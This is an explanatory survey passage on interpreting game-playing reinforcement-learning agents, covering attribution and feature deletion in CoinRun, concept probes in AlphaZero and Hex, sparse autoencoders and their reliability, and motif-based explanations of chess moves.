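*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applies attribution to a layer inside the network instead of to the pixels. The agent plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end. The agent's only reward is a fixed bonus for reaching the coin, a much sparser signal than most Atari agents receive. The value output therefore estimates the chance of completing the level, slightly discounted for time.

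The network has five convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns. Hilton and colleagues studied the third, whose 32 channels each give a grid of activations covering the screen. To measure how much each activation contributed to the value, they used integrated gradients. Write the value as $V(x) = F(a)$, where $a$ is the layer's activations for observation $x$. The attribution is

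$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

This method averages the gradient as all the activations grow from zero to their actual size, then multiplies the average by the activations. If an output has levelled off, like the score for the bright ball, the average still includes its earlier rise. The attributions add up exactly to $V(x) - F(0)$. Positive attributions mark parts of the screen that raise the estimated chance of success, and negative ones mark parts that lower it.

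With 32 channels at every position, this is still too much to read. Hilton and colleagues grouped the channels with non-negative matrix factorization. They made a table $X$ with one row for each screen position in a few thousand observations and one column for each channel, and approximated it as

$$X \approx WH, \qquad W, H \geq 0$$

where $H$ has only a few rows. Each row of $H$ is a fixed mixture of channels, which serves as one feature, and $W$ gives the strength of each feature at each position. If two channels always rise together at buzzsaws, for example, one row can cover both. The method can't handle negative numbers, so the researchers put the positive and negative attributions into separate rows of $X$. In practice each feature consisted mostly of a single channel. To label the features, they looked at the patches of real gameplay where each was strongest, and found features for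 coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left, among others.

The agent failed about one in 200 levels, and the features helped to explain why. In one failure, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent has no memory, so it drifted towards the hidden buzzsaw and detected it again too late. Another time, the coin feature responded to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, and the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for one step.

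Because these cases were hand-picked, the researchers also tested the features quantitatively. If a feature detects buzzsaws, deleting it should make the agent hit buzzsaws more often without affecting the rest of its play. To delete a feature, they changed the next layer's weights to ignore the feature's direction $v$, which is equivalent to applying $P = I - vv^\top / \lVert v \rVert^2$ to each activation vector before the original weights. Over 10,000 levels, deleting the buzzsaw feature raised failures at buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures barely changed. Deleting the feature for enemies moving left raised failures at those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. Failures at enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, possibly because enemies can turn around.

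This is stronger evidence than any of the Atari maps provide, because the features predicted which obstacles the edited agents would hit. But when the researchers made buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed at them in 32.20% of levels. The edit raised the failure rate only about 39% as much, so the network must also detect buzzsaws in ways that the analysis missed.

Attributions can also mislead about what matters. A coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every CoinRun level. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points there, the network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and the result would be much the same. A positive attribution to the coin also doesn't show that the policy heads for coins. Some CoinRun agents run past a coin that is not in its usual place.

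### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found readable features mainly in the layer that detects objects, and CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects. This led them to the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of description, such as whole objects, if and only if its training situations vary enough at that level. The reasoning is that a network with few situations to learn can memorise them without learning anything general. An agent trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised the number of steps left in each, and its features responded to irrelevant background objects.

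To test the idea, the researchers trained agents on seven different numbers of levels, with two agents for each number. Two of the researchers separately judged how many of each agent's eight features were interpretable, meaning that the feature consistently picked out the same objects and affected the value in a sensible way. The table gives averages over the agents and judges.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
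|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their training levels, so training performance would not have revealed the difference. The broad trend is strong, but the judgements are noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess the number of levels from how smoothly the value rose, and they stopped judging once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

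One of their other experiments fits the hypothesis less well. They tried to generate images that would strongly activate a chosen feature. This technique works for networks trained on photographs, but here it produced only clouds of colour. Retraining the agent with randomly generated artwork made the images it saw more varied, but the technique still produced clouds of colour. The researchers suggest that diversity may help only if the task requires the network to deal with it, and CoinRun requires little visual skill.

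The experiment with different numbers of levels covers one game and one network design, and nobody appears to have published a replication. If the hypothesis holds, a chess network trained by self-play should have readable features for arrangements of pieces, because these vary greatly from game to game. A comparable test would restrict the range of training positions while keeping the network and the rules the same.

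## Testing whether a self-taught network represents human concepts

Unlike a saliency map, concept probing can test whether a network represents a specific property. A researcher chooses a concept that people can define, such as "the queen can be captured", and checks whether a simple formula can recover it from the network's activations. AlphaZero suits this test well because its designers built in little chess knowledge beyond the rules.

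### How a concept probe works

1. The researcher writes a program that computes the concept's value $c_i$ for any position $i$. The value can be a number, such as the lead in material, or 1 for yes and 0 for no.
2. The network processes thousands of positions, and the researcher records the activations $z_i^l$ of one layer $l$ for each of them.
3. A linear model, the probe, learns to predict the concept from those activations.
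4. The researcher measures how well the probe predicts the concept in positions that it didn't see during fitting.
5. The researcher compares that score with a baseline, such as a probe fitted to the raw board or to a network with random weights.

For a numerical concept, fitting the probe means finding the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w^\top z_i^l + b - c_i\right)^2 + \lambda\,\lVert w\rVert_1$$

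where $N$ is the number of positions and $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. For a yes-or-no concept, a logistic function turns $w^\top z_i^l + b$ into a probability. The second term makes the probe sparse by pushing most weights to zero. A layer of AlphaZero has $8 \times 8 \times 256 = 16{,}384$ activations, and a probe that could use all of them freely might fit accidental patterns in its training positions.

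The bishop pair is the advantage of still having both bishops. AlphaZero's input includes 64 numbers that mark the player's own bishops, one for each square. A probe that gives each of these numbers a weight of 1, with a bias of $b = -1.5$, outputs 0.5 when the player has two bishops and −0.5 when the player has one. This probe detects the bishop pair perfectly from the raw board, so an equally good score at a later layer would not be evidence that the network had learned the concept.

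Whether a rook can capture the queen is harder to read from the board because it depends on the squares of both pieces and on whether anything stands between them. A linear probe on the raw board adds a fixed amount for each piece on each square, so it can't make the rook's contribution depend on where the queen is. If a probe on a later layer does much better, the network has probably computed part of the answer by that layer.

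The sparsity penalty makes it somewhat harder for a probe to find a concept that the network spreads over many units. A weight vector of Euclidean length 1 has a penalty of $\lambda$ if it uses one unit and $10\lambda$ if it is spread evenly over 100.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) applied this method to AlphaZero in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. Many of the concepts they tested for were terms in the evaluation function of the 2016 version of Stockfish, such as material, mobility, threats and king safety. The researchers programmed others themselves, including whether a player is in check and whether a pawn is pinned to its king. AlphaZero's designers had left out such hand-made features, so the researchers could use them to test what it had learned.

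The positions came from a database of human games. For each concept, the researchers fitted a separate probe at every layer and at many points in training. They drew the results as surfaces, which they call what-when-where plots, with training steps on one axis, layers on the other and the probe's score as the height. If the network learns a concept early in training and computes it halfway through its layers, the surface rises early on the training axis and halfway along the layer axis.

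The trained network represented many of the concepts much better than the untrained one did. Probes could predict Stockfish's total score, its assessment of threats, whether the player could capture the opponent's queen, and whether the opponent threatened checkmate in one move. The policy output ranks only the player's own moves, but a single pass through the network, without any search, also contained information about the opponent's possible reply.

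Scores did not always rise with depth. Late in training, material became harder to predict from the later layers, even though a linear probe can count pieces on the raw board. The plain count may be unnecessary once the network has used it to evaluate the position. A low score at one layer therefore doesn't mean the network lacks a concept.

A low score can also mean that the network's representation differs from the human definition. Many of the probe's worst predictions of Stockfish's total score were for positions where a player could immediately capture a queen. Stockfish's evaluation function counts that queen at full value because the engine handles captures through search. AlphaZero's activations plausibly already reflect the coming loss. If so, the probe's error comes from a weakness in the human label.

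McGrath and colleagues also ran the regression in reverse, predicting AlphaZero's value output from human concepts. When they used only the difference between the players' counts of each piece type, the fitted weights moved during training towards the standard chess-book values of roughly 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. With a wider set of concepts, material explained much of the value output early in training, and subtler concepts such as king safety and mobility gained weight later. These regressions are more directly related to play than probes are, because AlphaZero's search uses the value output to choose moves. They still show only correlation, since other properties correlated with material could produce the same weights.

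Much of this knowledge appeared in a short period, around 32,000 training steps into a run of several hundred thousand. Scores for many concepts rose quickly, and the weights in the value regression changed too. The network's reward was the same before and after. One plausible reason is that learning one concept helps the network learn others. Once the value output accounts for material, the search could give less weight to moves that lose a piece, which would give the policy output better targets.

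### Openings and a grandmaster's assessment

The researchers then looked at how AlphaZero's play changed over the same period, starting with openings. Early human players nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and other first moves became popular over the following centuries. AlphaZero, in contrast, began with similar probabilities for all 20 legal first moves and narrowed them to a few, which strong human players also favour.

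Separate training runs did not always settle on the same moves. In the Ruy Lopez opening, some runs came to prefer the classical reply of attacking White's bishop with a pawn, while others preferred the Berlin Defence, which develops a knight. Both replies are sound, and the reward does not determine which one a network will prefer, so two self-taught players of similar strength can have different habits.

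Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He found that the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely and made bad exchanges, which the version from 32,000 steps exploited. The version from 64,000 steps evaluated king safety better than the one from 32,000, which underestimated attacks against itself and overestimated its own. By 128,000 steps, the network was better at predicting which attacks would succeed.

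Kramnik's order, material before king safety, matches the order in the value regression. The agreement is useful because the two methods have different weaknesses. The regression depends on Stockfish's definitions, and Kramnik's assessment depends on one expert's reading of selected games. But Kramnik compared AlphaZero's play as a whole, including the search, so his comparison can't show that the representations found by the probes caused the improvement.

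### Encoded and used: the Hex study

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) paired probes with behavioural tests to study AlphaZero-style agents that play Hex. In this game, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build an unbroken chain between two opposite edges of the board. Pieces never move or disappear, and there are no draws. The main agent used a network with eight layers of 512 units and played on a 9 × 9 board. As the first player, it won about 92% of its games against MoHex, a conventional program that plays this board size perfectly.

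The nine concepts tested come from guides for human players. The simplest is the bridge, in which two pieces have two empty cells between them and either cell is enough to connect them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other. Six others also concern connecting or blocking chains. The remaining two, dead cells and captured cells, are places where a move is pointless. A dead cell, for instance, can't affect the result, whichever player fills it.

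For the probes, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards per concept, including counterexamples with the same numbers of pieces but with the pieces of the pattern scattered at random, so a probe couldn't succeed by counting. As a control, they applied one fixed rearrangement of the cells to every board and fitted new probes to the network's activations for these shuffled boards. This shuffling preserves all the information but destroys the geometry that matters in Hex. If a probe scores 95% on real boards and 70% on shuffled ones, the difference of 25 percentage points, called selectivity, is the part that depends on what the network has learned about the game.

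The behavioural tests measured whether the agent could act on a concept. To test a bridge, the researchers placed the pattern on a board and connected both players' pieces to the edges so that the bridge would decide the game. The opponent then filled one of the bridge's two cells. The agent passed if it filled the other cell, which won the game, and any other move lost. There were 100 such boards for each concept. For dead and captured cells, the agent passed if it never filled one while playing the game out against itself.

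By the end of training, the agent could use all seven connecting and blocking concepts to win. Probes detected most of them clearly, but selectivity was low for ladders, a pattern in which one player chases the other along an edge. Ladders can appear in so few places that the probes could learn them even from shuffled boards. Without the shuffled-board control, the high raw accuracy would have looked like strong evidence that the network represented ladders.

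Results for dead and captured cells were weaker in both tests. Selectivity was lower, and the fully trained agent still wasted moves on such cells in 25% of the tests. The training objective may explain this. The agent gets the same reward for a win however long it takes, so a pointless move in a won position doesn't reduce its reward. This gave it little reason to learn a concept that human players value. In one position where the agent was certain to win, it took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations.

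This also explains why the other tests had to use positions where the agent needed the concept to win. When the researchers left out the opponent's threat to win, the agent passed the tests less often, because it could ignore the bridge and still win later. An agent that fails a test without such a threat may still represent the concept but not need it to win.

Behaviour began to improve before probe accuracy did, and the full agent with its search passed the behavioural tests earlier in training than the policy output alone. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers a concept first and that the network absorbs it afterwards, as training pulls the policy output towards the search's visit counts. For a while, then, the agent used a concept that the probes couldn't yet find in its network. Neither a passed behavioural test nor a successful probe is enough by itself to prove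 both that the network encodes a concept and that the agent uses it.

Probes found some patterns best in the final layers when the patterns were already connected to the edges, and so would decide the game at once, but best in the middle layers when the same patterns stood alone and would matter only later. Lovering and colleagues see a similar tendency in the chess results, where later layers represented check best and earlier layers represented material best. They suggest that short-term concepts may need more computation or may feed directly into the choice of move, but they tested neither idea.

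The Hex network also had to learn the shape of the board, because its input is a flat list of cells that doesn't show which ones touch. The researchers used dot products to compare the first-layer weights for different cells. By the 15th of 20 checkpoints, the cells with the most similar weights were nearly always neighbours. The network learned this at about the same time as the other concepts, whereas a teacher might have taught it first.

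### Capture-the-flag agents trained from pixels

Both board-game networks receive an exact description of the position. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, probed agents that see only a first-person view of 84 × 84 pixels. The agents play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams, with two players each during training, try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base, and players can tag opponents to send them away. Each game lasts 4,500 steps on a randomly generated or randomly chosen map.

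Besides wins and losses, each agent learned from its own internal rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or seeing the other team capture a flag. People chose the events and whether each one counted for or against the agent. The sizes of the rewards started out random and evolved in a population of 30 agents. Losing agents copied stronger ones and sometimes altered the copied rewards slightly, so winning shaped the rewards through selection. Jaderberg and colleagues also trained a simpler agent by self-play with a single reward for the result of each game, and it learned nothing.

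The agents therefore had more human-supplied structure than AlphaZero in their intermediate rewards, but less in their input, because they had to learn from images what a flag or a teammate is. They trained on two additional tasks, predicting rewards and learning to change what appears on the screen.

The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and answered them from the game engine's record of the true state. They asked each question about five moments, from shortly before the present to shortly after it, which made 200 properties in all. They used logistic regression probes to predict each answer from the agent's memory state, using 4.5 million game situations. A probe's score is the probability that it gives a higher value to a randomly chosen "yes" situation than to a randomly chosen "no" situation, so guessing scores 50%.

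The agent encoded many of the properties, and encoded those about the past especially well. The probe scored 91% on whether both flags were lying loose away from their bases, compared with 70% for a simpler agent trained by self-play with the game's standard points. The full agent learned first about its own base, then about the opponent's base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and its teammate.

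A few single units also tracked properties of the game. One was active exactly when the agent's teammate held the flag. After 45,000 games this information was spread over many units, but by about 200,000 games a single unit encoded it. A policy's internal codes can thus become easier to read during training, even though the reward includes no term for readability.

Jaderberg and colleagues describe these concepts as emerging purely through reinforcement learning, since no one trained the agents to answer the questions. But the reward and the screen both gave strong hints. Several questions concern who has a flag, and picking up, returning and capturing flags were all rewarded events. The screen also displays the status of the flags. In one example, the unit that tracked whether an opponent held the flag responded first to the opponent carrying it, then to the on-screen display once the flag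 had been returned. The agent had to learn what the display meant, but it didn't always have to work out the state of the game from the scene. Unlike the Hex study, this one included no tests linking each concept to a decision, so it doesn't show whether the agents used the concepts they encoded.

### Limits of probing

A flexible enough probe can learn a concept from activations that contain little more than a copy of the board. Its accuracy then reflects the probe's training rather than the network's. Keeping the probe linear and sparse limits this problem, and the shuffled boards in Hex measure how much of it remains. But a simple probe can also miss a concept that the network represents, because the network may encode it in a way that no weighted sum of activations recovers. Low accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that a concept is absent than high selectivity is that it is present.

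It is harder to rule out that a probe is detecting a correlated concept. Suppose a network represents who is ahead in material but nothing about king safety, and the player who is ahead also has the safer king in 90% of the test positions. A probe for the safer king can then score 90% by detecting material alone. It would be wrong in all of the other 10%, so testing those positions separately would reveal the problem. Lovering and colleagues could build matched boards because Hex patterns are easy to generate. For chess, McGrath and colleagues relied on positions from human games, where concepts are correlated as they are in human play. Self-play may produce different correlations, and a probe fitted to human games might work less well on self-play positions.

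Neither remedy shows that the network uses what it encodes. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether failing to recognise a concept on a board led to a mistake on that board. All their tests for connecting and blocking also involve an opponent who is about to win, so an agent could pass some of them by learning to interrupt a nearly finished chain. A more direct test would be to intervene on the network along the direction given by the probe's weights $w$. Later work intervened in this way on the plans of a puzzle-solving agent.

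Even with perfect controls and interventions, probing finds only concepts that somebody has defined. *[Linkpost] Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, a post on the Alignment Forum, is positive about the chess results but expresses doubt that the approach will extend to more realistic settings, where people can't reliably write a program that recognises the concept. Chess is unusually well suited to probing because its players have spent centuries naming patterns and decades writing programs to recognise them. Human raters could label positions instead, but their labels would be noisier and more expensive, and they still couldn't label a concept that no person has.

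In a first attempt to work without labels, McGrath and colleagues applied non-negative matrix factorization, the method that had grouped the channels of the CoinRun agent, to AlphaZero's activations. Some of the resulting factors were interpretable. One roughly tracked how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. Many others had no obvious meaning. They could be concepts that people lack, mixtures of familiar concepts, or artifacts of the method, and the factorization alone isn't enough to determine which. Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) tested the first possibility by looking for unlabelled concepts in AlphaZero that grandmasters could learn.

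## Finding concepts that no human has labelled

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* looked for unlabelled concepts by factorizing the activations alone. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) start from AlphaZero's decisions instead. When the search ranks one line of play above another, they look for a direction in the activations that separates the two lines. If the same direction separates good lines from bad ones in many positions, it may represent a concept.

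They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They also assume that a concept is a direction in the activations, which is the assumption behind linear probes, so they accept that they will miss concepts encoded in a more complicated way.

### From a preferred line to a concept vector

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training, since these are more likely to be new to people. They took two versions whose playing strength differs by 75 Elo points, so the stronger should score about 61% against the weaker. They then selected the positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions' policy outputs differed on the best move.

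To decide which layers to examine, they ran 17,184 positions each from AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network. For each layer, they computed the rank of the activations, the number of independent directions the activations span. In layer 19, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. In layer 23, the policy layer, it was 6,771 and 6,544. The ranks of the raw inputs were nearly equal (728 and 730), so AlphaZero's games seem to use some directions in these two layers that human games do not.

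In each position, the search supplies a chosen line of $T$ moves and several weaker lines that branch off from it at different points. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations at move $t$ of the chosen line, and $z_{t,j}^-$ the activations at the same depth of a weaker line that branches off at move $j$. The concept vector $v$ is the solution of

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \geq v^\top z_{t,j}^- \quad \text{for all } t \leq T,\; j \leq T - 5$$

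The constraints require the concept to be more strongly present along the chosen line than along the weaker ones. For a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality points the other way. The researchers drop pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts, because the search may have chosen between them arbitrarily. Minimising the sum of absolute weights keeps the vector sparse. The problem is convex, so a solver can find the best solution without getting stuck in a merely local one. (As written, $v = 0$ satisfies every constraint, so a working version has to require some positive margin.)

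Suppose a layer has two units, and the margin is 1. At the first move the activations are $(3, 1)$ on the chosen line and $(1, 2)$ on the weaker line, and at the second they are $(4, 2)$ and $(3, 2)$. The constraints are $2v_1 - v_2 \geq 1$ and $v_1 \geq 1$. The smallest solution is $v = (1, 0)$, which uses only the first unit.

Layer 19 has 16,384 units, but a ten-move line gives only about 50 inequalities, so many vectors satisfy them, and the sparsest may fit that one position by accident. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their vectors apply to only one position or represent concepts that people already have, and they use two filters to remove these vectors.

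### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

The teachability filter checks whether another network can learn the concept from examples:

1. The researchers search for other positions where the same vector satisfies the constraints. They call these prototypes and divide them at random into a training set and a test set.
2. As the student, they take the latest training checkpoint of AlphaZero that agrees with the final network's top move on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. The student can play chess but rarely finds these moves.
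3. They train the student to match the final network's move probabilities on the training prototypes, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two.
4. They measure how often the student now picks the final network's top move on the test prototypes.

Another student got the same training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Any lesson from a stronger player may help, so this comparison shows how much of the gain comes from the choice of positions. Students taught with prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, they did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play.

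Students taught with prototypes also did better on random positions than those taught with random positions. The prototypes may be more instructive positions in general, in which case some of the gain on the test prototypes has little to do with the particular concept being taught.

The novelty filter compares AlphaZero's games with human games again. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a table of numbers, gives a list of basis vectors $u_1^h, u_2^h, \dots$ for the activations on human games and another list $u_1^a, u_2^a, \dots$ for those on AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the difference between the errors in rebuilding $v$ from the first $k$ vectors of each list:

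$$\min_\beta \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^k \beta_i u_i^h \Big\rVert^2 - \min_\gamma \Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^k \gamma_i u_i^a \Big\rVert^2$$

Schut and colleagues keep a concept only if the score is positive for every $k$ they try. Both lists come from AlphaZero's activations, so the score measures how typical a direction is of AlphaZero's games rather than what human players know. An idea that players already know could pass because the positions that call for it seldom arise in human games.

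Selecting for teachability removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 17 out of 1,000 candidate vectors would remain.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, next studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last phases at random and never named or described a concept. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

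| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The paper lists +6 for the fourth player, which doesn't match the counts. Together, the players went from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%).

Each player worked on different concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because with eight rises, two falls and whole numbers of puzzles, the standard error across concepts can't be below about 0.3. The gain is probably still real, since it could be as much as 2.7 standard errors above zero, but the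 evidence is much weaker than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

Even if the grandmasters' gain is real, it may not come from the concepts. No grandmaster studied AlphaZero's lines in unrelated positions before solving the concept puzzles, though the researchers had made that comparison with the student networks. The players may therefore just have learned to look for the kind of strange move that AlphaZero plays. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but they think players at this level are less open to such priming because they already search for unobvious ideas. They describe the study as a proof of concept.

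One of the concepts shows how hard it is to describe what a concept contains. In its first puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreats to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but the pawn's advance has weakened the black king's shelter. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and continue developing, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. In the second puzzle, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. The grandmaster called that idea "not natural". His score on this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

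Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans use tactical threats to improve the placement of the pieces over the long term, but they admit that the exact connection isn't clear. They also fitted a graph relating the discovered vectors to known concepts, which links this vector to gaining space and to recapturing material. None of this gives a definition that a player could apply to a new position, so if the grandmaster learned anything, it came from the examples.

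### Sparse autoencoders

Schut and colleagues solve a separate problem for each concept. A sparse autoencoder tries to find all of a layer's features at once, using only the activations. It is a small second network with two parts. For an activation vector $x$ with $d$ numbers, the encoder computes a code $f$ with $n$ numbers, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from the code. *SAEPO* (2026) gives the standard form:

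$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b$$

Often $\sigma$ simply replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

where the first term rewards accurate rebuilding and the second pushes most of the code to zero. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active for each input.

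*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies the method to robots that follow written instructions. It explains that a larger dictionary should help because a policy tracks far more quantities than a layer has units, so each unit mixes several of them. The larger dictionary has room for a separate direction for each quantity.

The sparsity penalty should lead the autoencoder to the right directions. In the earlier example, two units hold $d + m$ and $d - m$, where $d$ is king danger and $m$ is a lead in material. If $d = 2$ and $m = 0$, the activations are $(2, 2)$. A dictionary with one feature per unit needs strengths of 2 and 2, a total of 4. A dictionary with one direction of length 1 for king danger and another for material needs a single strength of about 2.8, so its penalty is lower. But if $d$ and $m$ are both 2, the activations are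 $(4, 0)$, and the first dictionary needs a total strength of 4 while the second needs about 5.7. The autoencoder therefore finds the two concepts only if they usually occur separately. If king danger and a material lead nearly always occurred together during training, it might learn one feature for both.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applied the method to chess. Poupart trained autoencoders on pairs of game trajectories, because a single position contains little information about a plan, and found features that he could relate to the agent's plans. His analysis was mainly qualitative, though he also checked for spurious correlations. Later work on chess networks connects such features into circuits.

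*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a task simple enough that the researchers knew which concepts an agent needs. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent sees nine objects and puts them into four buckets one at a time. A hidden rule determines whether each move is accepted. There are only two possible rules. Each assigns every shape to a bucket, and the two rules never assign a shape to the same bucket. For instance, circles go into bucket 1 under one rule and bucket 0 under the other. A single move therefore reveals the rule, so a good agent tries one rule and switches if the move is rejected.

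The agent is a six-layer transformer. It first imitated a scripted program's moves, mainly to learn which moves are valid, and then trained for 10,000 episodes by reinforcement learning. Afterwards the researchers froze it, recorded its activations and trained a sparse autoencoder on them. They added a third term to the autoencoder's loss, which is lower when a linear function can predict the agent's action scores from the codes.

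The comparison with known concepts used, for each concept, every feature that is right at least 80% of the time when it is active. At least one of these features was active in 100% of instances for the chosen bucket and 78.5% for the chosen shape. The combined groups were less precise than their members. When any of the selected features for a bucket was active, the agent was choosing that bucket only 51.3% of the time. This can happen when features share correct activations but have different false ones. If two features each have the same 80 correct activations and 20 different false ones, together they have 80 correct and 40 false, so precision falls from 80% to 67%.

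High coverage of buckets is also weak evidence that the agent formed a concept, because the activations came from the points where the agent chooses its move, and the added loss term encouraged features to follow that choice. One of the more interesting single features is active when the agent opens an episode by putting a circle into bucket 1, which succeeds about half the time. This is consistent with the agent testing one rule before it gets any feedback. Tan and colleagues didn't change any features to see whether the agent's behaviour changed, so they haven't shown that this one causes the move.

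### Doubts about the features and their scores

Two studies from 2026 give reasons to be careful with such findings. Both concern language models, where researchers have used sparse autoencoders most.

An autoencoder that has discovered real features should do much better than one left partly random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with versions in which the encoder or the decoder keeps its random starting values. These versions did only modestly worse when the language model ran on the rebuilt activations. A version whose dictionary could move only slightly from its random start closely matched fully trained autoencoders and sometimes beat them. When five features were used to predict a known concept, the partly random versions trailed by only 3–8%. A dictionary of nearly arbitrary directions can therefore score well on these tests.

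The tests also have problems. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the usual set of tests for autoencoders trained on language models. He scored the same autoencoder several times with different random seeds, followed scores during training, and built artificial activations from 16,384 known features to check the scores against known answers. Two tests failed, both of which delete the features most associated with a concept and measure the effect on probes. Both could score an autoencoder lower the longer it trained, and one correlated negatively with true quality when many features were deleted.

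The remaining tests were noisier than researchers had assumed. Chanin trained four versions of one design with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 measures could reliably distinguish the versions. Four of those seven measure how well the autoencoder rebuilds activations, which is weak evidence about meaning. On several of the other 27, a different version scored best with each seed. The most reliable test of meaning used probes on 113 datasets, up from five in the older form.

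Work on game-playing agents has mostly used less demanding checks than these. For example, Tan and colleagues report no comparison with a partly random autoencoder or an untrained agent. But in games, unlike in language, the experimenter can know the hidden rule, generate as many situations as needed and check exactly when a feature is right.

### Explanations that carry over to new positions

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, ask whether a stated explanation of a move still holds in new positions, without examining the network's activations. The explanation consists of motifs, which are yes-or-no properties of a board written as short Python programs. This makes a vague phrase like "active pieces" testable.

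For each of 100 positions from master games, Stockfish 18 continues play after the best move and after a weaker one. Boards that follow the best move and keep its advantage are positives, and boards that follow the weaker move are negatives. A language model receives four of each and proposes motifs that should be true of the positives and false of the negatives. The test uses 24 new boards: eight positives, eight negatives, and eight "nearby negatives", where play began with the best move but a later mistake lost the advantage. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

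Nearby negatives help rule out motifs that merely describe the board. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separates the positives from the ordinary negatives. But the pawn is still on d6 in the nearby negatives, which come after the later mistake, so the motif misclassifies them and scores close to zero.

Language models did poorly when simply asked for motifs. Their averages ranged from 0.031 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 0.173 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Many of their motifs named pieces on particular squares.

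Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, first has the model build a stock of general motifs by proposing one program at a time for 100 rounds. The model receives each program's results on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. A material advantage, for instance, is present in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. BinProp keeps a motif if the gap between these percentages exceeds one point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate a better one. To explain a move, it picks motifs that combine a large gap with a good fit to the example boards. All eight models' scores improved, to between 0.174 and 0.296, and Fable 5 went from the lowest to the highest. The method also raised every model's score in Go.

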